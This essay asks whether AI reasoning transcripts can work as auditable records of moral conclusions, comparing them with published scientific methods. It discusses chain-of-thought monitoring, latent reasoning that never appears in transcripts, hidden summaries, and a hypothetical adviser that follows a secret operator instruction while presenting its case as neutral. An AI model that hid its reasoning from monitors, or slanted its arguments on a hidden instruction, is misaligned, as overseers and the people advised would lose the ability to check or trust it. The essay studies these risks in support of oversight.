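# AI reasoning transcripts as auditable records of how moral conclusions were reached

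## What published methods do for trust in science

A reasoning transcript is the text that some artificial intelligence (AI) models write before giving an answer. On a moral question, such as how much weight people should give to the suffering of wild animals, a transcript may contain a list of considerations, a comparison of them and a verdict. Some writers propose that AI systems should in time do much of humanity's moral thinking, including thinking that people would never do themselves. If an AI then reports a moral conclusion that people did not work out, they could inspect the conclusion, any explanation that the AI gave afterwards, and perhaps the transcript. Scientists face a similar difficulty when they rely on experiments that they did not perform. Since the seventeenth century, they have usually dealt with it by publishing their methods in enough detail for others to examine and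 dispute.

According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), language models already write moral prose that human evaluators rate as thoughtful. But the prose alone does not show what inside the model produced the verdict, or whether rewording the question would have changed it. People who want to rely on such a verdict need an audit, in which someone other than the record's author inspects the record and can challenge what they find.

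### Reasoning models and their transcripts

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out extended reasoning before it gives a final answer. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which training makes the kinds of output that earn a reward more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one well-known case in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

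The transcript, which researchers also call the chain of thought, is the text that comes before the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the basic form of the training, the reward depends only on the final answer, and nobody grades the transcript directly. The transcript also serves as working memory. The network can carry out only a limited number of successive steps while it produces each piece of text, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written words. For hard problems, the transcript is therefore part of the computation, but only part, and Korbak and colleagues call transcripts incomplete representations of the reasoning behind an answer. They are interested in catching misbehaviour, and an incomplete record can be useful for that because a single line such as "Let's hack" is enough to raise an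 alarm. Someone judging a moral conclusion needs a fuller record, because the conclusion may depend on a premise the transcript leaves out.

Outsiders do not always get the transcript itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in its documentation that the reasoning text they receive is a summary and never the raw chain of thought.

### Why anyone would have AIs do moral reflection

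The philosopher William MacAskill named the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he argues that people today have probably made moral mistakes as deep as that of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. MacAskill would therefore have humanity first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then spend perhaps ten thousand years on moral inquiry before settling other stars, a short delay for a civilisation that may last billions of years. Toby Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). In passages quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*, he puts the long reflection between reaching safety and "achieving our potential".

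MacAskill would like AI systems to do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people continue to judge what is right. He allows that people might very gradually hand some of that judging to AIs, but he thinks it would be reckless to simply tell highly capable AIs to find out what is right and then do it.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about moral arguments and change their values in response. The author expects such AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle decisions that come too quickly for people to deliberate. The essay argues that consulting the AIs would not be enough, because people would ignore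 advice they disliked, and it compares a human veto to letting a novice overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the result of a chess game shows who played better, while the essay itself raises the worry that nobody can verify ethical answers as they can answers in many other fields.

Bentham's Bulldog does set conditions for the hand-off. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not pursuing hidden aims. The AIs should be good at philosophy, open to changing their values, coherent in their preferences and highly intelligent, and they should have done well with lower-stakes decisions. Surveys of professional philosophers and purpose-built tests could help to establish their philosophical skill. Once people had enough assurance of an AI's competence, they would ask it whether a conclusion is objectively right or merely one it approves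 of. Later essays are to explain where that assurance comes from. None of the conditions calls for a record of the reasoning that other people could examine, so trust in a conclusion would depend almost entirely on assessing the reasoner, a dependence that scientists have long tried to limit.

### Boyle's air-pump and its readers

In 1658 and 1659 the natural philosopher Robert Boyle had an air-pump built, largely by his collaborator Robert Hooke. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes how it worked. A glass vessel of about thirty quarts stood above a brass cylinder with a piston inside. The operator drew the piston down, opened a stopcock to let air from the vessel into the cylinder, closed the stopcock, and pushed the air out through a valve. Each repetition took more force as the air in the vessel thinned. The machine leaked, and its glass sometimes cracked. Boyle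 published his repairs too, including a paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water for mending the cracks.

Very few people could check Boyle's results on an air pump of their own. The historian Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, could trace only six or seven pumps from the decade after the invention, and is unsure about some of those. Yet Boyle held that an experience only one man had witnessed was not a matter of fact, so he needed more witnesses.

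One way Boyle got witnesses was to perform his air-pump experiments before members of the Royal Society, the new scientific association in London. For an especially important trial, he named the mathematicians Wallis, Ward and Wren as having been present. Hooke wanted witnesses to sign the Society's register of experiments. Boyle also tried to help readers build pumps and repeat the work, with little success. About seven years after the first trials, he had heard of only one or two other working pumps, and he later warned that anyone repeating the experiments would "find it no easy task".

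Shapin argues that Boyle earned trust mainly through his writing. Shapin uses the term "virtual witnessing" for a report that gives readers such a vivid image of an experiment that they don't need to attend or repeat it. Boyle deliberately wrote at great length, describing failed trials and admitting that the pump leaked. His engravings showed the actual pump rather than a diagram, and one included a dead mouse in the glass vessel. He separated his account of each experiment from his thoughts about its causes, and he wrote confidently about what had happened but often used "perhaps" when explaining why. A reader could then accept the observation and reject the theory.

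Shapin explains how Boyle won assent, not whether he deserved it. A skilled forger could have used the same devices. Even an honest report is selective, since none can include every circumstance that might affect an experiment (the biologist Peter Medawar later complained that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking behind them). The detail in Boyle's reports gave readers some reason to believe them because inventing it would have been risky, since other people had been in the room and he published under his own name. A language model can easily produce circumstantial detail, including false starts. Length and a candid tone are therefore weaker evidence in a transcript than in Boyle's reports.

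Three critics published replies to Boyle's first air-pump book, and he responded to each. The Jesuit Franciscus Linus accepted the observations but denied that the elasticity of air explained them. Thomas Hobbes attacked the whole practice of building knowledge on such machines. According to Shapin and Schaffer, he emphasized the pump's leaks and maintained that the glass vessel had been full all along. Boyle's method gave these very different opponents something definite to argue about.

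### Why the critics matter

The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, based trust in science on the institution rather than the individual scientist. He observed that fraud was remarkably rare, and thought this was because fellow experts scrutinize scientists' work, can test their results, and hold them to account. He found no satisfactory evidence for the alternative explanation that science attracts unusually honest people. Fraud now looks more common than he estimated, but his explanation does not depend on that estimate.

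Merton thought scientists shared four norms, one of which he called "organised scepticism". It requires them to suspend judgement and to examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, including beliefs that other institutions treat as sacred. The other three norms support that scrutiny. Scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. They should treat findings as common property and publish them so that others can examine them. Science as an institution should reward disinterested work and punish work that is not, so that even ambitious people have an interest in behaving well. Competition for priority helps by giving scientists a reason to look closely at one another's claims.

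This is awkward for the hand-off essay, in which Bentham's Bulldog rests much of the case on how virtuous AIs could become. If Merton is right, science earned its credibility without having to show that scientists were virtuous, and it is hard to see why moral inquiry by machines should be exempt from the scrutiny scientists face. A defender of the hand-off could reply that developers can shape an AI's character in a way that no university can shape a physicist's. Even so, outsiders would need some way to tell whether the shaping had worked.

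Scrutiny can also fail when all the critics share an assumption. The philosopher Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), starts from the fact that data alone never settle which theory to accept. Scientists always need background assumptions to connect the two. Longino's later essay *How Values Can Be Good for Science* gives the example of a hormone that correlates with a behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one already assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. Social values can enter unnoticed through such assumptions, and critics with a different point of view are the most likely to spot them.

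Not every kind of discussion will do, and Longino sets four conditions for criticism that can turn individual opinion into knowledge:

1. Venues: there are publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Uptake: the community does more than tolerate dissent, and its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. Shared standards: critics can appeal to public standards that make their objections relevant, and people can criticise the standards too.
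4. Equality of intellectual authority: agreement comes from critical dialogue among all relevant perspectives and not from political or economic power.

The last condition, which Longino later called "tempered equality", does not give everyone an equal say on every question regardless of training. Even so, Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, describes a serious objection to the account, which seems to require a scientific community to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, even Nazi race scientists, for the sake of diverse criticism. The usual defence appeals to uptake, presumably because such people do not respond to criticism. Hicks finds this inadequate and argues that their odious moral views are reason enough to marginalise them. That answer may work for biology, but it is harder to defend in moral inquiry, where part of the dispute is over which moral views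 are odious enough to disqualify a critic. Anyone auditing moral conclusions will therefore have to decide whom to admit as a critic without neutral grounds for the decision.

Longino's worry about shared assumptions also applies to one of the safeguards in the hand-off essay. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments might act only on plans that the leading AI models from several companies all support, which would help prevent any one company from promoting its own values. But Longino points out that an assumption held by every member of a community escapes criticism, and may even grow stronger because it has survived so much discussion. Her remedy is criticism from outside the community. If models from rival companies have learned from much the same writing, their agreement may reflect assumptions in that writing.

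### Trust among people who never read the method

Most people who trust a scientific finding have never read a methods section and could not judge one if they did. Merton warned that the public often cannot tell real science from imitations, which lets propagandists exploit its authority. Published methods can help even people who never read them, because they make a lack of successful objections informative. If competent rivals can read the method, have a motive to find fault with it and will be heard when they do, then a claim that has stood for years without a successful objection is probably fairly reliable.

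A rough calculation shows how much each part matters. Suppose a result has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance that competent rivals can read the method, the same chance that they then look hard enough to find the flaw, and the same chance that others listen when they report it. A real flaw would then be exposed about 73 percent of the time. If nobody has raised a successful objection, and sound results never attract one, the chance of a flaw falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If the chance that rivals can read the method were only 10 percent, the absence of a successful objection would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 19 percent, so a lay person would learn almost nothing from it. Because the three probabilities multiply, eager critics and a receptive profession cannot make up for a method that nobody can read, and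 publishing everything helps little if nobody has a reason to look.

A moral transcript doesn't need to be readable by everyone. But putting transcripts online would at most provide readers, who would still need a motive to look for errors and some power to get a conclusion changed.

### Four tests for a moral transcript

A published method lets others witness, criticise and repeat the work, and it establishes who is responsible for it. Each of these functions gives a test for a transcript meant to support a moral conclusion.

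Witnessing comes first because the rest depends on it. A reader should be able to follow how the model reached its conclusion closely enough that they don't need to have watched. A transcript has one advantage over Boyle's reports, which he wrote after his experiments, because the model produces the transcript as it works and has to use the text for hard problems. The test is whether the transcript contains the considerations that decided the conclusion.

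A transcript passes the test of criticism if an informed opponent can find the premise or step they reject and say what is wrong with it. Vague moral prose fails this test, even if it sounds sincere. A text alone cannot meet Longino's further requirement of uptake, because somebody has to answer the objection and the conclusion has to be open to revision. Archiving transcripts would therefore not provide a useful audit if nobody will reconsider the decisions they record.

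To repeat the work, other people need the question, the instructions, the same model or a comparable one, and a standard for what counts as getting the same result. Access may be a problem, as it was for would-be owners of air-pumps. Interpreting the results is a harder problem. When the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens reported a finding that seemed to conflict with Boyle's explanations, Boyle wrote that he questioned only "the staunchness of his pump", meaning whether it was airtight. Shapin cites this as a case of blaming the machine rather than the man. Both sides could check the pump for a leak. If two models reach opposite moral conclusions, it is much less obvious what the equivalent of a leak would be or how to find it.

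Responsibility is the test that a transcript is least able to pass on its own. Boyle advised his readers to distrust chemical experiments unless the reporter had done them personally or named a credible person who had. A transcript does not name anyone who vouches for it. It also need not show who chose the model, who wrote the instructions, whether someone ran the question several times and kept one answer, or who decided to act on that answer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale and Suresh, 2026) proposes a separate record that could fill much of this gap. It is a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that links the history of a model's data, training and deployment to the approvals that people gave along the way. An organisation could use it to reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. For a moral conclusion, the record should also name the people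 who adopted the conclusion and will have to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong.

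## A record of causes or a record of arguments

Scientific papers would often fail the test of witnessing, because authors rarely present their work in the order in which they thought of it. Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a BBC talk, complained that authors present their results as if they had expected nothing, and only then ask what the results might mean. He did not accuse them of reporting false facts. He argued that scientists actually begin with a hypothesis, which they get "by guesswork" and which decides what they observe and what they count as relevant. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, thinks Medawar is still largely right. The first figure in a paper often shows the last experiment performed, and readers do not learn which approaches the scientists chose not to pursue.

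Science works anyway, according to Medawar, because discovering an idea and testing it are separate acts. Scientists deduce predictions from a guess and check them by experiment, and if the predictions fail, they have to drop or change the guess. It doesn't matter whether the idea came from years of careful observation or from a daydream. Medawar had no complaint about the methods section, which describes the test and leaves out how anyone thought of the idea.

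In *Experience and Prediction*, the philosopher Reichenbach (1938) had already named the two sides of this distinction the context of discovery and the context of justification. He observed that actual thinking is vague and often skips steps, so someone who studies knowledge should replace it with a "rational reconstruction", an orderly series of steps that would justify moving from the starting point to the conclusion. His example was a mathematician who finds a theorem in one way and publishes the proof in another. A reconstruction is acceptable even if nobody actually thought that way, but it should still express what the thinker meant.

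An auditor can read a transcript as a record of causes or as a record of arguments. A record of causes is faithful if the factors it mentions are the ones that produced the conclusion. A record of arguments is good if its premises are acceptable and its steps follow, whatever produced the conclusion. A transcript can meet one standard and fail the other. It may accurately record muddled thinking, or it may give a sound argument that played no part in reaching the answer, which makes the argument a post hoc rationalisation.

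### The case for judging only the argument

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on who put them together or why, and rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. On this view, an auditor of moral transcripts can ignore what caused the model to reach its conclusion. That would make the audit much easier, because the whole argument is on the page. Nobody has to look inside the model, and a critic can point to the premise they reject. The audit would work even if the AI reached its conclusion by a process nobody understands and then wrote out the best case for it. Reichenbach thought a reconstruction of someone's reasoning was in a sense a better way of thinking than the original.

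The view is most convincing for deduction because, as Medawar pointed out, correctly deducing a conclusion from axioms also proves it. But a moral argument needs moral premises, which deduction cannot supply.

### Why causes matter more in ethics

Medawar could be relaxed about guesswork because an experiment would later test the guess. No experiment can show whether the world is better for containing an extra happy person. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that people can test their judgements about value only against their other judgements about value, together with the non-moral facts. Someone may therefore never discover a bad premise that fits well with their other beliefs.

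Causes also affect which considerations a reader sees. Suppose a very large number of considerations bear on a moral question, half on each side. An adviser that picked five at random would find that all five favoured one particular side about 3 percent of the time. An adviser that had settled on that side in advance, and looked only for support, would find five every time. The two might write the same list. Five considerations on one side and none on the other are good evidence about the balance of reasons if the search was even-handed, but no evidence if the adviser looked only for support, even if every item on the list is true.

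A third reason is that learning where a belief came from can remove the grounds for holding it. Suppose you think a colleague is dishonest, and then discover that you think so only because a rival paid a mutual friend to tell you. You no longer have a reason to think the colleague is dishonest, although you have not learned that the colleague is honest. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

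Street's debunking argument targets moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Creatures that valued their own survival and their offspring left more descendants, so natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, forming moral beliefs has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and anyone who arrived would have been lucky. Realists could answer that evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street replies with a simpler explanation, that valuing one's children leads one to protect them, which helps the children survive whether or not the value judgement is true.

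Street argues that if evolution distorted all our value judgements, we cannot count on centuries of reflection to have corrected them, because reflection assesses some value judgements by means of others. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering separately what follows if a particular moral claim is true and if it is false. Realists can then accept one side of the dilemma in the first case and the other in the second, so evolution makes moral knowledge no harder for them to explain than it already was.

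Street says that one could build the same dilemma from any cause of moral beliefs that meets two conditions. The cause must have shaped so many of them that treating it as a distortion would lead to scepticism, and the best scientific explanation of its influence must not mention moral truth. The training of an AI model could plausibly meet both. But an argument this general is of little use to an auditor, since it counts equally against every transcript and against the auditor's own moral beliefs. It is more useful to look for narrower causes. If an adviser had orders to reach a certain conclusion, the auditor can distrust that conclusion while still relying on other moral beliefs to judge it.

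### An adviser that favours growth

Suppose a regional government asks an AI adviser to choose between two long-term plans. The first would give the region 10 million people with an average welfare of 8, on a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The second would give it 20 million people with an average of 5. In the transcript, the adviser writes that the outcome with more total welfare is better. It multiplies population by average welfare, gets 80 million units for the first plan and 100 million for the second, and recommends the second. The government doesn't know that the company operating the adviser has instructed the adviser to favour growth.

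An official who reads the transcript as an argument can confirm that the arithmetic is right and that the recommendation follows from the principle and the forecasts. The official can also reject the principle, since someone who cares about average welfare would choose the smaller population on the same figures. And they can work out that the larger population has more total welfare only if its average is above 4. None of these conclusions would change if the official learned of the instruction.

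The official cannot tell from the argument why the forecast is 5. The evidence may have supported 5, or it may have supported 3.5 and the instruction raised the forecast to 5. The official also cannot tell whether the adviser had a reason for passing over average welfare, or whether it would have recommended the smaller population without the company's instruction.

How much this matters depends on how far the official relies on the adviser. An official who can assess the principle and the forecasts independently, and can think of what is missing, may reasonably accept the argument even after learning of the instruction. But if the official accepted the recommendation because the adviser seemed wise, that reason is gone. If the adviser would have recommended growth whatever the merits, its recommendation is no evidence that growth is the better choice. People who want AIs to do moral thinking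 that they will never do themselves would usually be relying on the AI in this second way.

### How well people know their own moral reasons

Demanding a causal record from an AI would be easier to defend if people could provide one for their own moral judgements, but in 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported evidence that they often can't. Participants heard a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged anyone who disapproved, pointing out that no harm had been done. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 percent of Haidt's participants found the siblings' behaviour acceptable at first and 32 percent did by the end. The other 68 percent still condemned it, and many eventually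 said that they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it to show that people had judged from an immediate feeling and come up with reasons afterwards.

Royzman and colleagues doubt this interpretation. Most of their own participants did not believe the siblings would be unharmed, which is a good reason for disapproval. The researchers could still manoeuvre participants into saying they had no reasons, but the participants later took this back. Once the researchers allowed for participants' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the estimated rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, did find some dumbfounding in interviews about four scenarios, where 17 percent of responses were admissions of having no reasons and 9 percent were bare assertions such as "it's just wrong". McHugh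 also notes that the evidence had until recently come from a single study of 30 people, never published in a peer-reviewed journal. Haidt's result therefore only weakly supports the claim that moral reasons are usually invented afterwards. If Royzman and colleagues are right, a transcript of such an interview would mislead by showing people giving up reasons they still held.

Stronger evidence comes from *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), in which 160 people in a park rated their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. When the researchers asked participants to read out and explain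 their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

The reasons these people gave supported the opposite of their original ratings, so those reasons cannot have produced the ratings. People noticed changes to more extreme ratings more often, but they still missed about a third of the reversals at the very ends of the scale. How often people notice depends heavily on the procedure. In the two later experiments in *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected only 12 percent of the altered answers in one and 41 percent in the other. Filling in a survey in a park is also very different from careful moral reflection.

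Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's, even though philosophers reflect on such cases for a living. Their larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. Of all respondents, 24 percent rated the two actions as morally equal if they read the switch case first, but 45 percent did if they read it second. Philosophers were not significantly less susceptible to the order. Among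 professors who specialised in ethics, the figures were 26 and 56 percent, though some of them read about a trapdoor instead of a push.

Wording had an even larger effect. Philosophers had to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak or a nuclear accident. When the description gave the number of people who would die, 79 percent chose the risky response, compared with only 32 percent when an equivalent description gave the number who would be saved. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce either effect.

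In the 2012 study, order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Depending on the order of the earlier cases, between 46 and 62 percent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. That would be troubling for anyone reading a record of arguments, because the principle the argument starts from would itself be a product of the order. The follow-up did not reproduce the result, with 59 percent endorsing the doctrine after one order and 62 percent after the other.

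Expertise may still help in places. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* tested five framing effects and, by a strict statistical standard, found only one that individually affected moral philosophers, compared with two for laypeople. But the two groups did not differ significantly overall, and nobody could have predicted by reflection alone where the philosophers would do better. Outside philosophy, *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes a similar pattern in participants' decisions about whether to grant a legal application. A philosopher who thinks that pushing the hiker is worse will probably explain that it uses a person as a means. They won't mention having read the switch case first, because they don't know that it mattered.

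### Whether AI faces a double standard

People cannot give a complete and accurate account of what caused their moral judgements. Readers still take a moral philosopher's argument seriously even if the philosopher cannot prove that the order of the examples had no effect on the conclusion. It would be unfair to reject an AI's argument for failing a standard that would also rule out nearly all human moral philosophy. Evidence that AI transcripts sometimes omit factors that changed the answer does not by itself show that AIs are worse than people at reporting what caused their judgements.

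But people do have to disclose some causes. A judge who owns shares in a company should say so before hearing a case against it, even though the judgement will set out its reasons in full. Nobody asks which precedent the judge read first. A financial interest is different because it is a known source of bias that the judge can report and the court can remove by assigning someone else. An operator's instruction to favour growth is similar, since the operator can disclose it and the adviser can work without it. Asking for a record of such influences holds AIs to a standard that already applies to people in positions of trust, and the operator can supply much of that record even if the transcript doesn't.

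There is also a case for asking more of AIs than of people. When one person's bias affects a moral argument, critics of the kind Longino wanted, who don't share that bias, can usually challenge it. This protection is imperfect because, as the experiments suggest, most people share some of the same biases. But a single AI model could advise many governments and individuals at once, and a hidden instruction would then bias all of its advice in the same direction.

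### Moral truth and the purpose of the record

How much the causal record matters also depends on what makes a moral claim true. For realists, a transcript is potential evidence about a moral fact that exists independently of the model and its readers. They want to know whether the process that produced the conclusion was sensitive to that fact, as a physicist wants to know whether an instrument responds to what it is supposed to measure. The causal record is therefore important to them, but it is hard to use because nobody has an independent measure of moral truth to check the process against. Realists who think careful readers can recognise true moral premises for themselves will rely more on the argument.

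Street rejects realism and describes one alternative on which a moral judgement is true for a person if it would survive scrutiny in light of all that person's other values. People can still be wrong on this view. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that belief would not survive such scrutiny. It also doesn't matter that evolution supplied the person's starting values, since a judgement's truth depends on those values wherever they came from.

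A transcript then has a different use, which is to let people check whether they endorse each step of the argument. This favours a record of arguments over a record of causes. The official choosing between the two populations would ask whether the principle of total welfare fits with everything else they care about, and the adviser's own values would not settle the question.

Causes would still matter, because endorsement is easy to influence. Hall and colleagues' participants endorsed, and even defended, moral positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's research judged the same case differently depending on what they had read before it. An adviser told to favour growth could put the most appealing examples first and leave out the ones that would make the official hesitate. The official might then sincerely agree with every step and still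 reach a conclusion that their own values would have led them to reject if they had seen a fairer selection of cases.

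## What a transcript leaves out

To tell whether the adviser chose its examples fairly, the official would need to know how the transcript was produced. The transcript leaves out much of that history because it happens before anyone asks the question or after the model finishes writing.

### How a model produces a transcript

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its final answers. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that the company tries not to score the reasoning text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. This also leaves the model with no direct incentive to write for a reader. A later auditor will not know which answers to moral questions earned a reward. If the scoring favoured economic growth, that preference would be in the network's billions of numerical settings, and the transcript might not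 mention it.

A model usually receives the operator's standing instructions before a user's question, and it may also receive documents, earlier conversation and notes saved from previous sessions. The regional government in the example would see only its own question, so an auditor who relied on the government's files would lack the rest of the input.

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after the words "the better plan is the one with the higher", the network gives "total" a probability of 55 percent and "average" 40 percent. The software draws "total", and the rest of the argument builds on it. The transcript would show a confident commitment to total welfare, but not that the model could easily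 have started from average welfare instead.

The model may also use a tool, such as a web search or a forecasting program, and the result is added to the text it is working from. The adviser's forecast that average welfare would be 5 might have come from such a program. If the record includes the request but not the result, or gives only a link to a page that has since changed, nobody can check the forecast. Pachocki adds that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AIs. Some of the reasons for one model's verdict may therefore be in another model's transcript.

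The model writes its answer separately from the transcript, and the two may give different reasons. Neither text shows how much the answer depended on the reasoning before it, so researchers have to test that by experiment. The developer decides whether outsiders get the whole transcript, a summary or nothing.

### Computation that nobody writes down

Most language models have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the network can take per token. A technique called recurrent depth raises this limit by running some of the layers more than once. A network with 100 layers that ran the middle 40 three times would take 180 steps instead of 100, without becoming larger. The extra steps produce numbers rather than words, so they never appear in the transcript. Researchers call such unwritten computation latent reasoning.

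In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company used the technique for only a portion of the model, and that it can make a model considerably cheaper to run. Several critics worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning.

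Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about being able to monitor transcripts, and the company's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes him as writing that Astra's depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could not do much in one step. Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the dispute had helped write the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity.

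Pachocki's number is a better response to the worry about Astra than to the worry about precedent, since a rival could go well beyond a factor of two. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because depth measures the number of steps, and a better-trained network may do much more in each one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. It rated the problems by the estimated time a student who is strong at competition mathematics would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while models the institute had tested earlier solved problems that would take the student 6 minutes at most. The abstract of the institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and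 colleagues, 2026), doesn't include these figures, but it states that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Recurrent depth may not be the main reason models leave reasoning out of their transcripts. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra more often produces "empty or nearly empty" transcripts, and that its transcripts contain less evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI was confident that the architectural changes had not caused this, and linked it to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, but so does making the underlying model better at predicting text, which is the basic aim of training a language model. If that is right,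 models would leave more of their reasoning unwritten even if every company gave up recurrent depth. OpenAI expects transcripts to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

### What the 40-minute figure means for moral questions

A separate estimate for Astra shows how much such figures depend on the choice of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used 37 sets of tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that Astra completes half the time without a chain of thought. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, so the tests were too easy to give a reliable result. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced one version of the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. Overall, they judged that the figure was probably 15 to 40 minutes,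 and possibly anything from 8 minutes to an hour. The corresponding figure for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

The results also varied widely by subject. Astra's figure was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 6 minutes for a set of abstract visual puzzles and 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent reduced the overall figure to under two minutes.

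None of the 37 sets is specifically about ethics, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one that gave a comparable number. A mathematics problem has a right answer, so researchers can time how long people take to reach it, but they can't do that for the question of how much weight to give wild animals' suffering. The 40-minute figure therefore doesn't show that Astra can do the equivalent of 40 minutes of moral reflection without writing. It also doesn't show how much Astra leaves unwritten when it is free to write.

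But the figure weakens the best reason for expecting a moral transcript to contain the reasoning that mattered. Korbak and colleagues explained that hard problems force a model to use the text as working memory, but many moral questions may not be hard enough to require this. The adviser's case for growth needs two multiplications and a comparison. Both GPT-5.5 and Astra scored 100 percent on a set of arithmetic tasks without writing anything down. A model like these could have chosen the larger population before it wrote a word, and then written out the arithmetic for the reader.

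If a model tests a principle against fifty cases and revises it after each one, every revision depends on the one before, and the model probably still has to write out a chain that long. An auditor therefore has more reason to expect the real reasoning in such a transcript than in a page of considerations followed by a verdict.

Even then, the meaning of the words may not explain the improvement. In the same study, the researchers added a count from 1 to 500 after each question. Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, although the numbers had nothing to do with the problems. Extra tokens let the network do more computation, whatever they mean. The gains on other tasks were mostly small, and on one task the extra numbers lowered the score. Still, an auditor can't assume that a model relied on the content of a transcript just because it did better with more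 text.

### Summaries in place of the raw text

Like Anthropic, OpenAI shows summaries instead of raw transcripts. It has hidden the raw text since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries in 2025. But anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read everything it writes.

An accurate summary can still leave out what a critic needs. Suppose the transcript shows the growth adviser trying out average welfare, noting that it favours the smaller population, and dropping it because "the client will want a clear answer". If a summary records only that the adviser compared two ways of measuring welfare, the official won't see the reason for dropping average welfare and so can't object to it.

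Pachocki's main reason for hiding the text is to protect it from pressure to supervise it, and a lesser one is to stop competitors from training their own models on it. If everyone could read the raw reasoning, a company would presumably find it hard not to train the model to avoid embarrassing passages. The model might then reason as before but write something more acceptable.

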